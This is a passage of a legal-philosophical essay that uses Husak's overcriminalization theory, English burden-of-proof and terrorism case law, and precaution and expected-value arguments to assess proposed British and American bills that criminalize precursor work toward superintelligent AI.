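In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), the American philosopher Douglas Husak offers more definite tests for when the state may punish conduct that does not always cause harm. He argues that Feinberg's theory works well for crimes like murder and arson but gives little help with such conduct, because almost anything carries some risk of harm. Even dropping out of school arguably makes a person more likely to commit crimes.

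Husak distinguishes complex offenses, which refer at least implicitly to some further crime, from simple ones, which do not. Attempted robbery is complex because it refers to robbery. Possessing a banned weapon is simple, and people have to guess what harm the legislature had in mind. Clause 14 is closer to the simple kind, although the definition of an accelerant reduces the guesswork by mentioning ASI. But clause 14 bans conduct because it might lead to the development of ASI, which is itself a preventive offense, banned because of what it might lead to.

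Husak proposes five conditions for both kinds of offense, though more tentatively for the simple kind. The first, which Simester and von Hirsch also impose, is that the eventual harm must itself be something the state could punish. Clause 14 easily meets this condition.

The next condition is high culpability with respect to that final harm. Selling a gun makes a shooting more likely, but Husak thinks this is not enough to justify punishing the seller. For attempt, solicitation and conspiracy, the Model Penal Code requires a purpose to bring about the crime. Husak leaves open whether knowledge or recklessness could sometimes be enough, but says that no theorist has suggested requiring less than recklessness for complex offenses. Clause 14, by contrast, requires only that the student intend to do her research. Husak similarly objects to punishing all drug users because some babies are born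 dependent on drugs. He finds it hard to see how men and infertile women could be even negligent about that harm. The student could likewise argue that doing research on her laptop does not make her even negligent about the harm superintelligence might cause.

The conduct must also make the harm more likely, and Husak wants evidence of this where common sense does not settle the matter. Supporters of clause 14 can reasonably argue that automated research in general increases the risk, because if AI systems can improve AI systems, the number of human researchers may no longer limit the speed of progress. The argument is much weaker for one student training tiny models. Husak expects the risk to vary a great deal between offenders and thinks each defendant should have a chance to show that her own act did not increase it, but clause 14 does not give her that chance.

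Another issue is proximity, or how close the conduct must be to the harm. A man who orders a disguise for a robbery has made the robbery more likely, but he has not yet committed a crime. Husak also imagines a law against getting drunk in a bar, intended to prevent road accidents. It would punish even the drinkers who were going to call a taxi, and so treat them as less than responsible. The student could still decide to keep her results to herself. Husak admits that he has no general rule for proximity and relies on analogies, so a supporter could choose different ones. For example, Husak says that illegally possessing radioactive material is harmful whatever the owner does with it. That comparison might suit the weights of a finished superintelligence, but it hardly suits the student's models.

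The last condition, which Husak endorses most cautiously, is persistence. In many places, someone who voluntarily abandons an attempt has a defense, and Husak would extend the idea to a person who picks up an illegal weapon to hand it to the police. The British draft contains no defense of abandonment, but it requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidental or unintended results. The student's experiments were neither accidental nor unintended, though she might get some leniency for helping the authorities catch somebody else. The Act would take effect three months after royal assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme. If automated research were already on the list of accelerants, there could be three months in which people who reported themselves risked prosecution.

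The case for prosecuting the chief executive is stronger, because he knows about the danger and his training run could itself produce a superintelligence.

### The seven constraints in *Overcriminalization*

Husak later developed a general theory in *Overcriminalization* (2008). He derived four constraints from criminal law itself and three from political theory, and he modeled those three on a test American courts use to decide whether certain laws are constitutional. Green's *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?* and Gardner's review of the book, also titled *Overcriminalization*, both set out the constraints and question some of them. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the student.

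| Husak's constraint | The student under clause 14 |
|---|---|
| The law must be designed to prohibit a nontrivial harm or evil | Satisfied, since the aim is to prevent a catastrophe |
| The conduct must be wrongful | Doubtful, unless breaking the rule is itself wrong |
| Offenders must deserve the punishment, including its severity | Not satisfied anywhere near the maximum |
| The law's supporters bear the burden of justifying it | The sponsors have to make the case |
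| The state must have a substantial interest at stake | Satisfied |
| The law must directly advance that interest | Uncertain |
| The law must extend no further than necessary | Not satisfied |

Husak uses doughnuts to illustrate the burden of justification. The freedom to eat doughnuts is not especially valuable, so a government worried about obesity needs only a modest reason to tax them or ban advertisements for them. It needs a much better reason to make eating them a crime, because people's interest in not being punished matters far more than their interest in eating doughnuts. Likewise, the student has a valuable interest in staying out of prison, even though the freedom to leave an AI agent running overnight may not be very valuable.

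Gardner thinks the first four constraints would hardly restrain an overzealous legislator. Everyone who proposes a new offense believes it is aimed at some serious harm. Whether breaking a law is wrong or deserves punishment depends on whether the law was justified in the first place, so neither wrongness nor desert can be used to test the law. Gardner prefers to ask whether a law actually prevents harm, and does so in proportion to the burdens it imposes. He points out that a ban can drive an activity underground, where it is more profitable and harder to supervise. AI research can also move abroad, where the draft would not reach it.

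The hardest requirement for clause 14 to meet is that a law extend no further than necessary, because a ban limited to large projects would prevent nearly as much danger without applying to the student.

A supporter might reply that legislators have to think about typical cases and can leave unusual ones to the courts. Green makes a related point against Husak, who he thinks sometimes confuses what a legislature should ban with whether a court should punish a particular person. But a court can make allowances for the student only if the law provides a way to do so. Under clause 14, the judge could pass a light sentence but would still have to convict her of a crime in the same penalty class as building a superintelligence.

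Nobody expects a judge to sentence her to life in prison. Even so, setting the same maximum for both crimes may be a mistake in a law meant to deter people. Jeremy Bentham argued that punishments should give someone tempted by two crimes a reason to choose the lesser one. A company that has already automated its research faces the same maximum whether it stops there or goes on to build a superintelligence, so it has less reason to stop. Judges would presumably impose much heavier sentences for building a superintelligence, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

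### Making guilt easier to prove

The British draft also lightens the prosecution's burden of proof, which matters most to the engineer. On a charge of reckless development, prosecutors must prove a substantial risk that her work would develop or facilitate ASI. Under clause 8(2), the court presumes that risk if her work resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or is even "materially connected with" one. The presumption applies if her model gets better at breaking into computers, however far away superintelligence may be.

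Clause 8(2) does not say whether she can rebut the presumption. The next subsection expressly allows for "evidence to the contrary", so a prosecutor could argue that the omission in clause 8(2) was deliberate. A court would probably let her rebut it anyway, given the sentence she could face.

Clause 8(3) presumes that she acted with reckless disregard if she failed to take a prescribed precaution and the failure is materially connected with the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Suppose the regulations require developers to filter hacking manuals out of their training data, and she leaves them in because a model trained without examples of attacks is bad at spotting weaknesses. The breach alone would lead to a fine, but together with the two presumptions it could help convict her of an offense with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. She could defend herself by producing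 evidence that she acted reasonably.

Individuals also have a general defense under clause 22(2), but they must "show" three things:

- that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount or contribute to an offense
- that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so
- that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it

The word "and" joins the three conditions, so a defendant must prove all of them. Clause 22(1) would treat a technician who keeps the student's computers running as having committed her offense too. He meant no harm and had no reason to suspect anything, so he took no steps to avoid it. A sensible court would hold that no steps were reasonably required of him. But someone who honestly did not know, and should have, fails the second condition and could be convicted of a very grave crime for what amounts to negligence. The student probably fails the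 first, because she intended to let the agent do the research.

In English law, the prosecution normally has to prove guilt, as the House of Lords held in *Woolmington v DPP* (1935). Parliament can make exceptions by placing a legal or evidential burden on the defendant. A defendant with a legal burden must prove that her defense is more likely true than not. A defendant with an evidential burden only has to point to enough evidence to raise the defense, and the prosecution must then disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt.

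In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with a bag of cocaine said he did not know what was in it. The statute required him to "prove" this, and the maximum sentence was life. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought that a legal burden would be incompatible with the presumption of innocence, and that courts could use the Human Rights Act to read "prove" as imposing only an evidential burden. Lambert lost his appeal because his trial had taken place before the Act came into force.

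*Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) reached the opposite result for a man who was drunk in charge of a car. The Lords upheld the legal burden on him to prove that he was not likely to drive it, because he was best placed to know his own plans and the penalty was fairly small. In a case decided alongside it, about membership of a banned terrorist organization, a majority reduced the burden to an evidential one, because an innocent person might have found the defense very hard to prove and the penalty was up to ten years in prison.

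Clause 22(2) looks much more like *Lambert* than *Sheldrake*. The maximum sentence is life, and the defense concerns what the accused intended and could have known, which is central to whether she deserves blame. "Show" is also a milder word than "prove". A court would therefore probably treat the burden as evidential. The Terrorism Act 2000 expressly makes the burden evidential for several of its defenses, and the drafters could have copied that provision.

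But changing the burden would not narrow the offense. The technician could raise his defense more easily, though he would still need all three parts of it. The student would gain almost nothing, because the facts are against her.

### Evidence from terrorism law

Britain has used very early offenses against terrorism for decades. Lee calls the earliest of them "pre-inchoate" because they cover conduct even before preparation. She sees them as extending criminal liability both to earlier conduct and to more people. Clause 14 does the first, and clause 22 does the second.

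| Offense | Conduct | What connects it to the eventual harm | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 5 | Any preparation for terrorism | Intention to commit terrorism or help someone else commit it | Life |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 57 | Possessing an article | Circumstances that give reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose | 15 years |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing information | Information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist | 15 years |
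| British draft, clause 14 | Pursuing a precursor accelerant | A listed goal that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible | Life |

Only section 5 carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and it requires a terrorist intention. Clause 14 has the same maximum, but its mental element is closer to that of section 58, which does not require any terrorist purpose. Clause 14 also lacks section 58's defense of reasonable excuse. It has only the general defense, which does not depend on whether the defendant had a good reason.

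Even the reasonable excuse defense can be narrow. In *R v G* (2009), a mentally ill prisoner had collected information about explosives, apparently to provoke the prison staff. The House of Lords held that this was not a reasonable excuse, and that the prosecution did not have to prove a terrorist purpose. Parliament later widened section 58 to cover viewing such material online, even once, and raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fifteen. Opponents of preventive offenses worry about this kind of expansion.

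Clause 14 could be expanded even more easily. The Home Secretary may add to the list of accelerants, and the drafters evidently meant both Houses of Parliament to approve each addition. But clause 6(5), which is supposed to require this approval, refers to regulations made under clause 6(5) itself, while the power to make them is in clause 6(4). On a literal reading, additions would follow the default procedure in clause 39, under which regulations take effect unless Parliament objects. A court might correct this obvious mistake, but a new crime punishable by life imprisonment should not depend on that.

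Broad offenses also give prosecutors a great deal of power. In *R v Gul* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a student who had posted videos online, some showing insurgents attacking coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The judges held that the statutory definition of terrorism covered attacks on armies as well as civilians. They were uneasy about its breadth, as was David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. The Crown answered that prosecutors would use their discretion sensibly. The court found this argument unattractive because it left officials to decide what is criminal when Parliament should have done so itself.

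Anderson did not oppose early intervention in general. Lee quotes him describing such offenses as a way for the country to "defend further up the field". The discretion in terrorism cases also has a safeguard, because most of them need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The British draft does not require this consent, so a private citizen could begin a prosecution against the student, although the Director could take it over and drop it.

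These cases suggest that judges will usually apply a broad preventive offense as Parliament wrote it, even when they dislike the result, so the student should not count on a court to narrow clause 14. The cases do not prove that terrorism law mostly catches harmless people, since many of those convicted under section 5 were planning to kill.

### Whether principles can hold the line

Peter Ramsay, a legal theorist at the London School of Economics, doubts that Husak's principles would restrain such laws. In *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship*, he argues that Britain's terrorism and money-laundering offenses are compatible with those principles once they are understood as protecting vulnerable potential victims. Husak's theory may therefore legitimize the laws he wanted to limit.

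The same could happen with AI. A government might say that people cannot live securely while anyone is free to automate AI research, and that the student harms them now by adding to their insecurity. The government could then more easily claim a substantial state interest, and perhaps call her conduct wrongful. This argument is a weaker answer to Husak's earlier demand for high culpability, since accidentally making people feel unsafe is a poor reason to imprison someone.

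Ramsay also objects to preventive law on democratic grounds. A law that punishes people for failing to reassure others about their future conduct treats citizens as threats to one another, when a democracy needs them to trust each other enough to govern together. Supporters of the bills can answer that an elected Parliament would impose the ban, whereas nobody elected the companies now deciding whether to build a superintelligence. This answer is strong when applied to the chief executive but less convincing when applied to the student, who has not tried to decide anything for anyone else.

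### The research people would give up

Green says one drawback of an overbroad crime is that it discourages useful or harmless conduct. With AI, some of that conduct might make superintelligence less dangerous. Clause 6 defines automated AI research to include testing and validating AI systems and devising ways to evaluate them. A safety researcher could be committing the clause 14 offense by letting an agent work overnight, using methods it chooses itself, to look for signs that another model is deceiving its users. The Home Secretary might try to exempt such work by regulation, but the draft does not expressly allow this.

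Prosecutors might never bring such a case, but university lawyers have to advise researchers before anyone knows that. With penalties this heavy, they will tend to advise against the research. Careful researchers are the most likely to follow that advice, while a company determined to build a superintelligence in secret has already decided to ignore the law.

Husak warns against relying too heavily on arguments like this, because they would also apply to laws that almost everyone supports. Few people would want to legalize domestic violence even if punishing it were ineffective or counterproductive. But domestic violence is wrong whether or not the law prevents it, whereas the main reason to ban the student's research is to make a catastrophe less likely. If the ban also stops people from finding ways to avoid the catastrophe, its justification is weaker.

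### Replies to the objection

Frederick Schauer, who wrote the opening chapter of *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, points out that all criminal law is partly preventive. Even a law against murder exists partly to reduce the number of murders. Early offenses are also not new in England. *Book review* (2015), another review of Ashworth and Zedner, mentions possession offenses and the old power to bind people over, which lets a court act when it expects a breach of the peace. These points defeat the claim that punishing before harm is always improper, but they do not help much in deciding how early to punish, or whether a life sentence is appropriate when the defendant meant no harm.

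Antony Duff gives a partial defense of inchoate crimes that does not rest on prevention. Someone who shoots at his enemy and misses has still wronged him by attacking him, so the state can punish him for what he did, not just for what might happen next. But in *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, Duff also complains about the spread of what he calls ancillary offenses, which cover conduct that might contribute to another crime or make it harder to detect. His example is the Terrorism Act's offense of failing to give the police information. The British draft similarly requires suppliers of computing power to report customers they suspect of breaking the law, but the penalty for failing to report is only civil.

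Duff's defense of attempts does not transfer easily to AI, because none of the three defendants is attacking anyone. Supporters of the bills can use this point to argue that punishing only those who intend a catastrophe would exempt almost everybody capable of causing one. Police investigating a bomb plot can wait for proof of what the suspects intend, but they could watch an AI company for years without finding any intention to hurt people, because there probably isn't one. The company might still cause a disaster.

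That is a good reason to accept recklessness, which Husak does not rule out. A recklessness standard would allow the state to prosecute a chief executive who knew the danger and went ahead. But it does not explain why clause 14 should not require at least recklessness. The prosecutor could be required to prove that the student knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

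## The case for punishing earlier when the harm could not be undone

Supporters of the bills would say that the law might act too late if prosecutors had to prove the student knew of the danger. The state can usually still respond after a crime has done its harm. If it fails to stop an arsonist, it can punish him, compensate the owner and watch the next suspect more closely. None of that would be possible after human extinction. Supporters conclude that legislators should step in earlier for superintelligence than for arson, although this would mean punishing some people whose work would never have hurt anyone.

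### What supporters say

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, makes this argument by comparing superintelligent AI to the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists who built the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says leading AI scientists are now reporting the opposite, because they see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people. He wants governments to ban superintelligent AI rather than wait for companies to stop "gambling with humanity's future".

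Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists". He regards it as a threat in its own right, not a weapon that a country could own. His view is close to the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes their remedy as an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Even they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay.

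Bernie Sanders puts more weight on who gets to decide. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," he said when announcing his bill, according to his office. The Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 open letter that Browne signed with more than 800 other prominent people, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe and the public has consented to it.

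These supporters claim that the harm would be enormous, that nobody could reverse it, that there might be no court left to punish it, and that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the claims do not all support the same law.

### Counting expected deaths

Risk analysts compare an unlikely disaster with a likely accident by multiplying each one's death toll by its probability to get the expected number of deaths. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. A one-in-a-million chance still comes to 8,000, about five times the number of people who die on Britain's roads in a year.

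The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people often fail to appreciate numbers like these. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, appealed to a similar idea in a House of Lords debate in January 2026, saying that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry (Hansard, 2026).

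But this multiplication produces alarming results for almost any research that could conceivably lead to disaster. Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, some people feared that the collisions would create a strange kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below one in 50 million. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this limit still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. If expected deaths were enough to justify criminal punishment, the laboratory's director would have needed much better evidence of safety to avoid it. The collider ran for more than two decades without destroying the Earth, but this is weak reassurance because nobody would have survived to report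 a disaster.

The American bill is particularly open to this objection. As Reason points out, it defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the listed traits. The word "could" sets no minimum probability. The list narrows the ban, but someone still has to decide what belongs on it, and nearly every useful ability could lead to superintelligence in some scenario.

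A second difficulty is that the 80 million figure covers the total risk, while a criminal court tries one defendant at a time. The defendant's share depends on how the danger arises. Suppose five companies each run a project with an independent 0.2 percent chance of killing everyone. Together they create a risk of about 1 percent. Stopping the chief executive's company would remove about a fifth of that risk, or 16 million expected deaths.

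Now suppose that the five companies are racing, that only the winner will build a superintelligence, and that it will have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, no matter which company builds it. If the chief executive drops out, one of the other four companies wins and the risk is still 1 percent, though the world may have gained a little time. If the risk does depend on who wins, and his company was the most careful of the five, dropping out may have increased the danger.

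The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applies this reasoning to countries. Its president, Daniel Castro, says in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that China will not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does, so a ban would give China an advantage and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks.

Every company in the race could make the same excuse. If they all did, they would together be running a 1 percent risk of human extinction, and none of them would accept responsibility for it. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. That seems right, and it supports the sponsors, who want to stop all five companies at once. But it supports them only as far as they can do so,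 and Sobel concedes that his bill may not bring about an international agreement on its own.

For the student, the numbers become absurd. If the world's AI research carries a 1 percent risk of extinction and her experiments account for one ten-millionth of that risk, her share is eight expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. That would make her experiments far more dangerous than drunk driving. But nobody has measured the one ten-millionth, and a figure a thousand times smaller would be just as easy to defend. If her results helped someone detect a dangerous system, her share would be negative. Almost all of the eight deaths come from the size of the world's population, which a court can't use to judge what she did.

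### Keeping the choice open

Supporters think the law should intervene so early both because of the size of the harm and because extinction would leave no opportunity to correct the policy. Smoking kills millions of people every year, but governments can try a tax, see whether it works and then try something else.

In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward. He distinguishes two more useful meanings. A choice can be irreversible because it removes the flexibility to change course later, or because it causes the loss of something unique that nothing else can make up for. Human extinction would be irreversible in both ways.

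Economists can calculate the value of flexibility. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later, and people pay for that right because they may know more by then. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied similar reasoning to land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but it can't restore a valley it has flooded. In a 2006 article, Sunstein turns this into a rule for regulators. If a harm is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

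Suppose a government can let a company build a superintelligence now or make it wait ten years. There is a 90 percent chance that the design is safe, in which case building it now produces 100 units of benefit, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case building it does 500 units of harm. Waiting reduces the benefit of a safe design from 100 units to 80, because people go without the benefits for ten years.

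| Choice | If the design is safe | If the design is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, test, and build only if it is safe | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 80 | −500 | 22 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth almost twice as much. The tests need to catch only a little over a third of the dangerous designs for waiting to be the better choice, as long as they never reject a safe one.

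Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If nobody learned anything from ten years of research, the government would do better to build now. A permanent ban is the worst option here, because it gives up the benefits even when the tests show that the design is safe. This is a problem for the American bill, which describes its ban as permanent, though a later Congress could repeal it. The Statement on Superintelligence fits the theory much better because it includes conditions for lifting the ban.

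Pessimists can defend a permanent ban by assuming that a dangerous design would cause a loss of 1,000 units instead of 500. Under this assumption, building now has an expected value of −10, and waiting without learning anything and then building has an expected value of −28. Never building is therefore the best choice unless the tests work. This is roughly the disagreement between people who want a pause for safety research and people who doubt that the research will succeed soon.

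Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers a broader theory. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from household materials, cities might not have lasted long, and physicists could not have undone the discovery. *Nick Bostrom*, a short introduction to his work, stresses that innovation proceeds largely by trial and error, which becomes more dangerous as technology becomes more powerful.

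Safety law has mostly developed by trial and error too. Governments wrote rules for steam boilers after boilers exploded. A supporter of the bills can say that this method doesn't work when a single error could kill everyone, so the rules for superintelligence have to come first.

Bostrom's hypothesis, however, is only that if the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, the world as it is now organized will probably not survive drawing it. He does not say how to recognize one, and a government that treated every invention as a possible black ball would have to stop invention altogether. He considers much stronger policing and global governance as remedies but recognizes that they would also be dangerous. A government able to watch every laboratory could also watch its opponents, and a dictatorship with that power might be very hard to reverse.

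### When no court might remain

A criminal penalty deters people only if they expect to be alive to suffer it. If a developer's AI causes human extinction, no one will be left to prosecute or be punished. A law against only causing extinction could therefore never be enforced, so to deter developers, the law has to punish earlier conduct.

The economist Steven Shavell gave the general version of this argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Making people pay for the harm they cause encourages them to take care, but it works badly when they couldn't pay for all of it or would probably not be sued. In those cases, rules that apply before any harm occurs are more useful. Extinction is the extreme case, because no company could pay for it and nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

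English law has long dealt with a smaller version of the same problem, since someone who kills the king and takes his throne will also control the judges. The Treason Act 1351, which is still in force, makes it treason to "compass or imagine" the monarch's death, as long as the plotter has done something to show it. This is a respectable precedent for punishing early when success would put the offender beyond the reach of the courts. But the plotter intends the killing. Treason law applies long before the harm, but it still requires a guilty purpose, which the chief executive and the student both lack.

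The argument also depends on how complete the disaster would be. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel as saying that an uncontrolled superintelligence "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". But most of the country's judges would survive a nuclear strike on one city, and they could try whoever was responsible. Only extinction or a complete loss of human control would make it impossible to enforce the law afterwards.

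The threat of prison could deter a developer even if the prospect of dying along with everybody else does not. Such a developer probably thinks the catastrophe is unlikely. If a chief executive puts the risk at 1 percent, he faces a 1 percent chance of death and a good chance of becoming one of the richest people in history. Almost all of the 80 million expected deaths would be other people's. He might well think again if starting the run also brought a 50 percent chance of prison. A law that threatened his rivals equally would also remove his excuse that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

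This argument is persuasive about companies, which have shareholders, offices and lawyers, but less so about someone ready to go to prison to build a machine they think will end all disease, or a laboratory working secretly for a foreign government.

The irreversibility of the harm also does less to support very long sentences than one might think. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If that holds for AI developers, the British draft's registers of computing power may deter them more than the threat of life imprisonment. A regulator could also act before the catastrophe by suspending a training run. The need to act beforehand is therefore a reason for some kind of early control, and for punishing people who defy it,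 but not necessarily for making the research itself a crime.

Legislators would also have great difficulty learning from mistakes in the law. Human extinction will not have happened when a court tries someone for risking it, so every defendant will be able to say that his work did no harm. Legislators can check an alcohol limit for drivers against crash figures, but they will never have such figures for human extinction. Smaller accidents may provide clues, but legislators will have to rely mostly on theory and expert judgment, both to write the law and to assess whether it is convicting the right people.

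### A risk that people never accepted

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the American bill in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times. He thinks superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and he objects to people "playing such games" with it. One can share his objection without thinking that disaster is likely. A stranger who bets your house on a horse race wrongs you even if he is likely to win and does win.

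Placani's argument that imposing a risk can itself be a harm gives this some philosophical support. But people constantly impose risks on each other without asking permission. Anyone who drives to the shops, for example, slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way. Requiring consent for every risk would rule out most everyday activities.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), an article about compensation for accidents, George Fletcher distinguished acceptable risks from unacceptable ones by asking whether they are reciprocal. Drivers create about the same danger for one another, and in exchange they all get to drive. A pilot who flies over a house endangers the family inside, but they do not endanger him, so Fletcher thought he should pay if he crashes into the house. By this standard, the chief executive is like the pilot, but endangers everyone in the world. The student is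 more like an ordinary driver, if she creates any risk at all.

It is harder to say what would count as consent. Nobody can ask 8 billion people, and some would certainly refuse. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for widespread public consent, which seems to mean something close to a large majority, but the minority would still face a risk they had rejected. If elected representatives can consent on everyone's behalf, the sponsors will have to accept decisions that go against them, and President Trump has said he will encourage superintelligence. But American voters cannot consent for people in Kenya or Japan, who would die as well. The argument from consent therefore fits an international agreement better than one country's law.

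A ban raises the same question about people who would have benefited. A woman with an incurable cancer never agreed to wait for the cure. Supporters can reply that she has a right not to be killed, but no right to have a medicine invented for her. Most legal systems treat killing as worse than failing to rescue. But a ban stops others from attempting a rescue, much as the coast guard might stop a private lifeboat because it could sink and take others down with it. The coast guard may be right to do so, but it owes the people in the water a good reason.

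### Precaution in both directions

Both sides can use Sunstein's work because he is also one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before they have proof. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts weak versions of it, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Even this weak version rules out the crude objection that Parliament must wait for proof that superintelligence will kill people.

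Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require caution until someone has shown that an activity is safe, an approach Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry". In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that these versions give no guidance because there are risks on every side. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until he is sure it is safe protects some patients from side effects but lets others die of the disease. Under strong precaution, he may neither approve the drug nor withhold it. Sunstein says people think the principle tells them what to do because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

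The same problem arises for superintelligence if it could help prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered plague that would otherwise kill billions of people. A rule against any policy that might lead to catastrophe would then forbid both building superintelligence and banning it. Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than find himself "asleep at the wheel", Common Dreams reported. That is sensible if a false alarm does little harm, so the case for a ban depends a good deal on how much harm the ban itself would do.

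Castro of ITIF argues that with a ban, Congress would give up large benefits over dangers that are mostly "speculative". He says more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance science and lower families' bills, and he wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He is right that the bill's sponsors say little about lost benefits, but much of his own case is also based on predictions, and the cures that a ban would prevent are as hypothetical as the catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence need not take away AI's existing uses, though a badly drafted one might.

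Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a more careful estimate of what waiting would cost. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model considers only people who are alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would reduce everyone's yearly risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy whenever

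(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97 percent. If successful AI would extend average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the same calculation gives a limit of about 33 percent.

The choice in this model is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. He finds that an early launch is favored both when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when it is very slow, because waiting barely lowers the risk. If the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best option in the model is never to launch.

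By his count, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, so it takes roughly 470 days for deaths to reach the 80 million expected from a 1 percent risk of extinction. If superintelligence prevented all of those daily deaths from the day it arrived, which nobody should expect, a pause that removed the 1 percent risk would save lives overall only if it lasted less than 16 months. If superintelligence prevented one death in ten, the pause could last almost 13 years. The result depends so much on a guess about future medicine that neither side should put much faith in it, but it does show that some people would die because of a delay.

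Bostrom does not present this as his final view. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that it omits important factors, including the interests of future generations, who could lose far more from extinction than from delay. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said that, all things considered, he would not endorse its exclusive focus on existing people. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58 and doubts his chances of living to 65 if the race continues, calls the paper's support for moving fast abhorrent.

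The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient with heart disease decides for himself whether to have the operation, whereas developing superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy children and people who had refused. But the bills' supporters have to explain why the pause should begin so early. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The ban on precursor work would stop development near its start. Supporters can answer that nobody knows exactly how far off the technology is, and that a company about to build it first may not want to stop.

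Punishment also does irreversible harm. A judge can free someone who was wrongly imprisoned, and the government can compensate her, but she will not get the years back. Those years count for almost nothing in a calculation that starts with 80 million deaths. That is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation, since it would justify imprisoning almost anyone in the name of preventing extinction.

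### Limits that supporters could accept

Supporters can set a minimum probability below which the law ignores a danger, however bad it would be, so they do not have to defend every conclusion that a large enough catastrophe might seem to justify. The atomic bomb project reportedly had such a threshold. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that the physicist Arthur Compton told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had turned out to be more than about three in a million. A rule like this would protect both the physicists with their collider and the student.

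A risk limit would be somewhat arbitrary, since a risk just below it is nearly as bad as one just above it. A company might also divide a dangerous project into pieces that each fall below the limit. A legislature could deal with that by counting related projects together, as tax authorities do when people split up a transaction. The more basic problem is that nobody can calculate the risk of an AI project from known laws of nature, as physicists could calculate Compton's number.

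Neither bill contains a minimum of this kind. The "substantial risk" in the British draft refers only to the risk of developing or facilitating ASI, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that the resulting system would probably hurt anyone.

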